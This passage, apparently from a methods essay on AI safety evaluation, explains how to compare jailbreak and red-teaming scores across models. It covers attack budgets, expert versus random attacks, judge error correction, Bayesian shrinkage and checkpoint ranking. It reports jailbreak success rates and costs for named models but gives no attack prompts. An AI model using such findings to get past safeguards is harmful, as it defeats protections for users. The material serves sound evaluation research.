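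A model can also look dangerous because it helpfully answers test requests that are borderline or allowed. The earlier study had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the same 160 requests on the first try, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

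Scores published under the same benchmark name can measure different things. The original HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, applies 16 attack methods. The results on AIMS's *HarmBench* page come from a Stanford leaderboard, which gives models each request directly and uses a different classifier to grade the answers.

These objections apply to comparisons. One verified break still proves that a model can fail, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming has this use. Testing doesn't need to be as equal for a list of models with known failures as it does for a ranking of how often they fail.

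### How attacker effort changes the order

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attack methods on 200 harmful requests, allowing each method up to 100 calls to the target model per request. On one Llama model, one method succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for another method. After 100 calls, the second method was ahead, with 96.0% to the first's 91.5%. The methods also differed in how much work they did between calls, so the paper separately counted calls to the attacker's own AI model. None of the methods that used such a model needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every success level.

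Their results also show that the ranking of target models can depend on the attack, even when the number of calls is equal. With 100 calls, one method had a success rate of 54.5% on GPT-4o and at least 71% on each of two open-weight OpenAI models, so GPT-4o looked safest. Another had a success rate of 85% on GPT-4o and at most 58% on the other two, so GPT-4o looked least safe.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested eight methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. On one model, one method in its original form led another by 64% to 32%, but it trailed by 16% to 66% when both could produce at most five responses per request. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method ran, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal. The researchers did not repeat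 the whole experiment to see how much the results varied by chance.

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attacker's skill matters. It reports on 1,000 attacks that a computer assembled at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer specified. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

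| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided trials |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance raised the attack success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. If the expert had tested only Gemini and the computer only Grok, Gemini would have looked seven times as vulnerable as Grok, although Grok was more vulnerable in both sets of trials.

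FAR.AI avoided that mistake by running the same attacks on all four models. The only exception to the "identical conditions" described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* was the maximum response length, which was about 16 times as long for Claude and GPT as for Gemini. This probably made little difference, because Timm and colleagues found signs of a response being cut short in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shorter limit.

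The leaderboard's main measure is the expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, which was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. This avoids the problem of counts that grow with testing, but it depends on the developer's price per query. Halving that price would roughly halve the cost of a jailbreak without weakening any safeguard. For Claude and GPT, FAR.AI gives only a lower bound of more than $14,000. This bound rises with the number of failed trials, so if unbroken models had faced different numbers of trials, their ranking would partly reflect how much each had been tested.

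### How judge errors enter a score

A judge decides whether each response is unsafe. It may be a person, a keyword search or another AI model. Suppose it flags a share a of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true rate is p, the expected danger score q is

q = ap + f(1 − p).

Two equally unsafe models can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models respond unsafely half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, so the model scores 46% on average. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the model scores 60%. The researchers also cite a case in which judges often mistook safe answers from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, an error that was rare with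 other models.

An evaluator who knows a and f can solve for the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(a − f).

If people estimate a by labelling n₁ unsafe responses and f by labelling n₀ safe ones, separately from the n attempts being scored, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀]/(a − f)².

The first term is the sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge. Dividing by (a − f)² enlarges all three, and the effect is larger when the judge is worse at telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

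Model D, the best tested of the four in the running example, has a score of 30% and a standard error of 2 points. Suppose its judge catches 75% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 37.5%. Its standard error is 2.8 points if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly, and 3.9 points if the evaluator estimates them from 100 labelled responses of each kind. Unlimited further attempts on D would reduce the 3.9 points only to 2.7, so more labels would eventually improve precision more than further attempts would.

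If the judge has the same error rates on every model, correcting for them rescales all the scores in the same way. Neither the raw order nor the order by posterior mean changes, although a fixed threshold such as 40% must apply to the corrected rates. If the error rates differ between models, the order can change. Suppose the judge never flags a safe response but catches 90% of C's unsafe responses and 75% of D's. The correction raises C's score from 32% to 35.6% and D's from 30% to 40%, which puts D ahead, whereas shrinking the uncorrected scores would leave C ahead.

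Scores can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack method at 96.0% with a keyword search, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with an AI model that followed written criteria. The method ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The keyword search counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but 31 of 50 sampled responses only restated the request. The order of the target models was more stable, with the same model averaging highest under all three judges.

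When a request counts as broken if any response to it is flagged, more attempts mean more false alarms. If a model never misbehaves but a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of its responses, independently of one another, 21% of requests will appear broken after ten attempts and 90% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues gave one model 50 unaltered requests, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, all three judges they used had found 0% of requests broken. With 100 attempts, the judges' figures were 100%, 80% and 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading put the share at about 42%.

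### Checking FAR.AI's judge

Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. After they had reviewed the disagreements, the results were:

| Model | Responses labelled | Unsafe, according to people | Unsafe responses the judge missed | Safe responses the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 85 | 24.7% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 228 | 161 | 23.0% | 3.0% |
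| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | Unknown | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 0 | Unknown | 2.0% |

Before the review, the miss rates were 31.5% for Gemini and 24.5% for Grok. The judge had also missed five GPT-5.5 responses that were first labeled unsafe, but a second blind reading found them safe. The reviewers rechecked only responses where the judge and the first label disagreed, so the review could lower the measured error rates but not raise them.

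The miss rates for Gemini and Grok are similar, which supports the claim by Timm and colleagues that judge error does not affect the comparison between models. But the rates cannot be estimated for Claude and GPT, because neither produced an unsafe response for the judge to miss. Of the four models checked, the leaderboard ranks only Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three are predecessors of ranked models.

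The miss rates also depend on how Timm and colleagues drew the sample. For Gemini and Grok, they balanced the sample between responses the judge had flagged and responses it had passed. Of the 102 Grok responses it had passed, 37 (36%) were unsafe. If the judge flagged only a tenth of all Grok's responses, and 36% of the rest were unsafe, it would miss about 77% of the unsafe responses, compared with 23% in the balanced sample. Evaluators who want to correct a score should therefore label a random sample or reweight a balanced one.

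Judge error is still unlikely to explain the gap between the strongest and weakest models. People reviewed random samples of 100 Claude responses and 100 GPT responses and found none unsafe, which puts each model's rate of unsafe responses at no more than about 3%, with 95% confidence.

Comparisons between areas are less reliable because the judge's errors can decide whether an attack reaches the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. The judge missed 33% of unsafe responses in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. If it missed them at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail, while one that worked on 85% of cybersecurity requests would pass.

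### Making scores comparable before ranking them

The safeguards in place can also differ between tests. They include a model's training to refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning. If a model complies with 10% of attacks and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers, the attack success rate is 10% with the filter off and 1% with it on. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the developer's API, the service through which programs reach the model. The rates with and without a filter may both be useful, but a ranking should not mix them.

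Before using any of the ranking rules, an evaluator needs to equalise four things or adjust for the differences:

| What differs | How to equalise it | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Give every model the same number per request | Use the logs to reduce larger budgets to the smallest |
| Attacker effort | Use the same attacks, or equally skilled testers with equal time | Test some models both ways and estimate the difference |
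| Judge accuracy | Use a judge with similar error rates on every model | Correct each model's score with its own error rates |
| Safeguards | Test every model as the public meets it, or every model without filters | Publish separate lists |

Estimating the difference between two protocols requires a suitable scale. Expert guidance raised Grok's success rate in FAR.AI's trials by 71 percentage points and Gemini's by 44, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not work. But the guidance multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by similar factors, about 50 for Grok and 47 for Gemini. An evaluator could use such a factor to convert expert-guided results into random-search ones. However, two models are too few to establish that the factor holds generally, and it would not help with a model that had no successes under either method.

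Some differences between protocols will remain. If they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the evaluator can add their variance, w, to the squared standard error:

posterior mean = m + (X − m) · v/(v + s² + w).

If w corresponds to a typical difference of 5 points, the posterior means are 28.5% for C, 28.0% for B, 27.8% for D and 27.4% for A. D drops from second to third because its 525 attempts reduced only its random error.

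This adjustment does not work when more testing pushes scores in one direction, as with "broken at least once". If nobody recorded the number of attempts, the evaluator should leave such a score out of the ranking and report the break separately.

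## Ranking models, checkpoints and prompts

Even when scores are comparable, empirical Bayes works well only under three conditions. There must be many candidates, because the evaluator fits the prior to their scores. The candidates must be interchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to be more dangerous than another, or any two to be especially alike. The random errors in their scores must be independent. Large collections of attack prompts can come close to meeting these conditions, but lists of models and series of checkpoints usually do not.

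### How many models it takes to fit a prior

The simple estimate of the spread of true rates subtracts the mean squared standard error from the variance of the scores and takes the square root. Suppose k models have normally distributed true rates with variance v, and each has standard error s. Then

estimated spread = √((v + s²) · χ²/(k − 1) − s²),

where χ² is a chi-squared random variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the expression under the root is negative, the estimate is zero. For a true spread of 10 points, the results are:

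| Models | Middle 95% of estimates if s is 10 points | Chance of estimating zero if s is 10 points | Middle 95% of estimates if s is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 22.9 points | 32% | 1.9 to 17.9 points |
| 15 | 0 to 16.5 points | 7% | 6.1 to 13.8 points |
| 50 | 5.4 to 13.7 points | 0.1% | 7.9 to 12.0 points |

Testing each model more narrows the range, but four models say little about a population however well the evaluator measures them.

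Errors of this size can change the ranking. Ranking the four models in the running example by posterior mean gives the order C, D, B, A under the true spread. With 50 models, an estimate of the spread at the bottom of the wider range would give D, C, B, A, and one at the top would give A, B, C, D.

An evaluator who had only those four models could not rank them this way. The variance of their scores (52) is less than their mean squared standard error (86), so the estimated spread is zero and all four would get the same posterior mean, 30.8%.

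### Models from the same developer

The effective number of candidates is even smaller when models are related. Suppose 15 models come from five developers, three from each, and the variance in true rates is 100, half of it between developers. The average of the 15 true rates then has a variance of 50/5 + 50/15, or 13.3, compared with 6.7 for unrelated models. The 15 models are therefore only as informative about the population mean as 7.5 unrelated ones.

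Models in the same family can share measurement errors as well as similar true rates. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ranked 61 model configurations by how often jailbreaks succeeded, and again using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. The adjustment moved 43% of the models by at least ten places, and models in the same family tended to move in the same direction. Compared with the adjusted ranking, the raw one mostly made Grok models look too dangerous and GPT and Gemini models too safe. Shrinking a Grok model's raw score toward the Grok average would not correct this, because the average has the same bias.

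### Models that answer the same prompts

Evaluators usually give every model the same prompts. If those prompts are unusually good at provoking unsafe answers, all the scores will be too high. Let v be the variance of the true scores, s the standard error of each measured score, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two models. The measured scores then have an expected variance of v + (1 − ρ)s², because the shared part of the error doesn't spread them out. An evaluator who estimates v by subtracting all of s² gets v − ρs² on average. If the standard deviation of the true scores and the standard error are both 10 points and ρ is one half, the estimated variance averages 50 instead of 100, and the evaluator shrinks the scores too much.

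Shared prompts make direct comparisons more precise, however, because the shared error cancels. Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts. One misbehaves on 60 and the other on 50, including 40 on which both do. The gap is 5 points, and treating the scores as independent gives it a standard error of 4.5 points. But only the prompts that separate the models matter: 20 on which only one model misbehaves and 10 on which only the other does. The standard error of the gap is therefore

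√(20 + 10 − (20 − 10)²/200)/200 = 2.7 points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals for such paired differences. Its software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for model A, which has had 11 attempts.

Pairing can also help when one model has answered only some of the prompts. Suppose D's 525 prompts included A's 11, and both models misbehaved on five of those 11. A's score of 46% would then seem to be the result of difficult prompts. Adding the difference on the shared prompts, which is zero, to D's full score gives A an adjusted score of 30%. If the two models vary equally from prompt to prompt, this adjustment reduces the error when the correlation between their results is above one half and increases it when the correlation is lower.

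Scoring every model with the same judge also makes their errors correlated. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Some of the four middle-ranked models changed places, but the safest and least safe models almost never did.

### Stating a prior instead of fitting one

When there are few models, setting the prior's spread in advance from earlier tests of similar models is often safer, because a spread estimated from only a few scores can come out as zero by chance. If the evaluator publishes the spread before testing, nobody can suspect that it was chosen to favour a particular developer.

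The evaluator must also decide how much weight the prior gets. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predicted results for 79 pairs of an AI system and a benchmark, using at most 31 results from each pair. They took the prior mean from 17.7 million earlier responses but gave it the weight of only two results. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, combined across six amounts of data:

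| Prior mean | Weight of the prior | Error |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier responses | 2 results | 0.2003 |
| 50% for every pair | 2 results | 0.1996 |
| From earlier responses | 32 results | 0.2288 |

The earlier responses did not improve the predictions on average, and giving them too much weight made the predictions clearly worse. One likely reason is that 46 of the 79 pairs had no model-specific prior mean, so they used the average for all models.

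A prior that weak would hardly discount uncertain models. With a mean of 20% and a weight of two results, it would give A a posterior mean of about 42% and D about 30%, and all four models would stay in the order of their raw scores. The Beta(3, 12) prior used earlier has a weight of 15 attempts because the models in the example differ from one another much less than Ergun and colleagues' benchmarks do.

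Evidence from a different kind of test can also mislead. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on four mathematics benchmarks and compared rankings based on one randomly sampled answer per question with rankings based on 80. One method took its prior from a run in which each model always chose its most likely next word. This prior gave the best rankings on three benchmarks but did not help on the hardest. When all four were pooled, its ranking agreed less with the 80-answer ranking than the one from a uniform prior did (0.79 compared with 0.87, where 1 means identical orders).

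An evaluator who cannot justify one prior can use several. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating results under a set of plausible priors and reporting the range. For prior spreads between 5 and 15 points, A's posterior mean runs from 22.6% to 33.0%, and D's from 28.6% to 29.8%. The evaluator should then say that the order of A and D depends on the prior.

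### Checkpoints as a sequence

Within one training run, a checkpoint saved after 10,000 steps probably behaves more like the one saved at 9,000 than the one saved at 1,000. Shrinking all the checkpoints' scores toward one mean would hide a steady rise in danger, especially if the evaluator had tested the later checkpoints less.

A better target for each checkpoint is the estimate for the one before it. Let e be that estimate and P its variance, and let q be the variance of the usual change between neighbouring checkpoints. Then

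new estimate = e + (X − e) · (P + q)/(P + q + s²).

This is the usual shrinkage formula with e in place of the population mean and P + q in place of v. Engineers call it the Kalman filter. An evaluator who has the whole series can also run it backward, using later checkpoints' scores to revise the estimates for earlier ones.

Suppose the previous checkpoint had an estimated rate of 12%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and rates usually change by about 3 points between checkpoints. If the next checkpoint scores 30% with a standard error of 9 points, shrinking that score toward the previous estimate gives 14.5%. Shrinking it toward a population mean of 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, would give 25.5%.

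The lower figure is better if training changes behaviour gradually. But if the developer has just switched to new training data, a sudden jump may be real, and smoothing would hide the change the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator can use a larger q at such points or test the suspicious checkpoint again. If more testing cut the standard error to 2 points and the score stayed at 30%, the estimate would rise to 25.8%.

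### How much scores vary between checkpoints

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary late in training on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. Its signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, also divided by the mean. On one science test, the score of a model with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints.

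They then tested whether the order of small models trained on different data predicted the order of larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in prediction accuracy between benchmarks, though neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to it. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-benchmark average. Averaging checkpoint scores also helped to predict a training run's final ranking from its earlier checkpoints.

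Scores on some benchmarks varied a lot between checkpoints, even though the choice of questions added little error. A standard error based only on the number of attempts misses this variation. Developers should average over it when comparing two training methods, because it gives little information about either method, but not when choosing which checkpoint to release, because users will get that particular checkpoint, including any unusual behaviour.

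These results may not carry over to safety tests. Capabilities usually improve during training, so researchers often look for benchmarks whose scores rise steadily. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) used this standard, along with measures of noise, to choose Hindi benchmarks. It dropped four, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. There is no reason to expect danger scores to follow a steady trend, so irregular scores may reflect real changes in behaviour.

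### Reporting the worst or best checkpoint

A developer who reports only the most extreme checkpoint is subject to the winner's curse. If 30 checkpoints have the same true rate and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score overstates the rate by about 4.1 points on average, and the lowest understates it by the same amount.

Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this bias, because luck in the choice of prompts affects all the scores alike. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the bias falls by half. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints before choosing one also helps. With averages of five, the independent errors would be only 0.9 points and the bias at most about 1.8. It is still safest to retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts.

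### Prompts and the shape of the prior

A red team may have thousands of attack prompts and only a few attempts with each. This setting is the closest to the one empirical Bayes was designed for, because each prompt has little data but the collection has a lot. The estimated variance of 15 models' scores has a standard error of about 38% of its value, compared with about 6% for 5,000 prompts, even if only one prompt in twenty works often and the rest almost never do. The prompts need to be distinct, because a hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one candidate than to a hundred.

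The shape of the prior matters more for prompts than for models. Suppose 95% of prompts produce an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time and the other 5% do so 60% of the time. No single beta distribution has this shape. The next table compares the correct posterior means with those from a beta prior that has the same mean and variance:

| Unsafe results | Posterior mean with the beta prior | Correct posterior mean |
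|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 3 | 27.2% | 50.1% |
| 2 in 10 | 18.8% | 55.6% |

The beta prior puts the last two prompts in the wrong order. Under that prior, 2 successes in 10 attempts suggest a success rate near 20%, but in this population a prompt that has worked twice almost certainly belongs to the dangerous group.

A mixture of several beta distributions can represent separate groups. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of one to four beta distributions to results on mathematics and science questions. They used five attempts per question to estimate how models would do over 60. They averaged the errors for two measures. One is the chance that all 60 attempts succeed, and the other is the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

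| Benchmark group | Questions per benchmark | Error using observed rates (points) | Error using the beta mixture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Math | 30 to 53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| GPQA | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

Observed rates do badly here because they imply that a question with no successes in five attempts has no chance of success in 60 attempts. The mixture's advantage disappears when there are enough attempts to measure the outcome directly, and Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct estimate in that case.

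Mixtures are not always necessary. On GPQA with five attempts, the selection rule always chose a single beta distribution. But these were reasoning questions, and the aim was to estimate totals for a whole benchmark, not to rank its questions. Evaluators of attack prompts should compare a single beta prior with a mixture on held-out attempts.

A fixed prior that ignores the other prompts can fail badly. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts ten times each and never gets an unsafe answer. With a separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each prompt, the worst prompt's rate of unsafe answers has a posterior median of about 43%. Under this prior, ten safe answers still leave each prompt some chance of a high rate, so at least one of the 1,000 probably has one. With a prior fitted to all 10,000 safe results, high rates would instead be rare.

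### Choosing which prompt to try next

Kher and colleagues used fixed priors of this kind, but for only 15 to 100 prompts per benchmark, with many answers to each. They studied how to estimate the number of prompts on which a model's success rate exceeds some threshold, such as refusing a harmful request 95% of the time. If g is the posterior probability that the success rate on a prompt is below the threshold, that prompt contributes g(1 − g) to the variance of the count. Their simplest method always tries the prompt whose next result should reduce this variance the most.

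Compared with trying every prompt equally often, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers on two benchmarks for AI agents, and over 50% fewer on one that compares chatbots. It did not help on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was 95%. The model refused most requests nearly every time, and confirming that a refusal rate was above 95% took many answers per request. With thresholds of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to show that the rate was above the threshold for most requests, and the method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers.

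Choosing prompts separately for two models can create a false difference between them, because each model gets a different mix of prompts. Kher and colleagues therefore choose prompts that are informative about both models and test both on each prompt. In a simulation with very few answers, this method identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal sampling.

To find the worst prompts with the same method, an evaluator could use each prompt's tail probability as g.

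### Behaviour too rare to observe

If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe answer, 1,000 sampled answers will almost certainly all be safe. Many such prompts will have identical results, so neither the raw scores nor a fitted prior can rank them.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular word or word fragment a small language model's top choice. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead used the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their method splits the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities. For example, nine steps with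 a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a billion.

When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, the new method beat the strongest alternative on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the alternative could win because it tended to estimate too high. An evaluator who mainly worries about missing a dangerous prompt might therefore prefer a method with a known upward bias. Both methods need access to the model's activations, and the experiments don't show whether they would work on large models.

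### Hierarchical models in use

The UK AI Security Institute already uses shrinkage in evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's software, which fits a statistical model with several levels, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within subject areas and subject areas within AI models. Estimates at each level shrink toward the level above. The institute, the EU AI Office and Australia jointly tested two AI agents' hacking skills, and the analysis used HiBayES, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

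An example in the HiBayES paper shows how uneven testing can distort an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The overall HiBayES estimate is instead midway between the two subjects' rates. A danger score that combines several hazards needs the same correction if some hazards have many more prompts than others.

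HiBayES works with the logarithm of the odds, which separates small rates that look alike as percentages. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95% on one benchmark. Safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to danger scores of 4.3% and 0.1%, a much larger relative difference.

Luettgau and colleagues state their priors openly, so they are easy to check. In a comparison of two models, their prior made a spread above about 3 points unlikely for true rates near 20%, while the spread in the running example is 10 points. A prior that narrow does little harm with thousands of answers, as in their comparison, but it would shrink a lightly tested model's score far too much. For tests of AI agents, they used a wider prior that allows a spread of roughly 16 points.

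Their rule treats two models as equal if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky when testing is uneven. In the running example, D's interval runs from about 26% to 33% and A's from 12% to 44%, so the two would count as equally dangerous. But A's interval is wide enough to contain D's only because A has had so little testing.

Even a near-certain ranking may apply only to the conditions of the test. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. They trained each method on 50 random samples at each of five training-set sizes, and used a hierarchical model to account for luck that the methods shared by training on the same sample. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, the probability that one leading method was better than another was 100%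 with 50 training examples but 2% with 200. Both results were nearly certain but in opposite directions, so the true order probably changed with the amount of training data. More repetitions at only one of those sizes would not have revealed this.

No published study appears to have applied r-values, or a similar rule for matching the true top list, to AI safety scores. HiBayES produces the posteriors needed for such a ranking, so an evaluator who already uses it could calculate tail probabilities and r-values without running more tests. No one has tested whether ranking by these measures would identify more of the truly dangerous models or prompts than ranking by posterior means.
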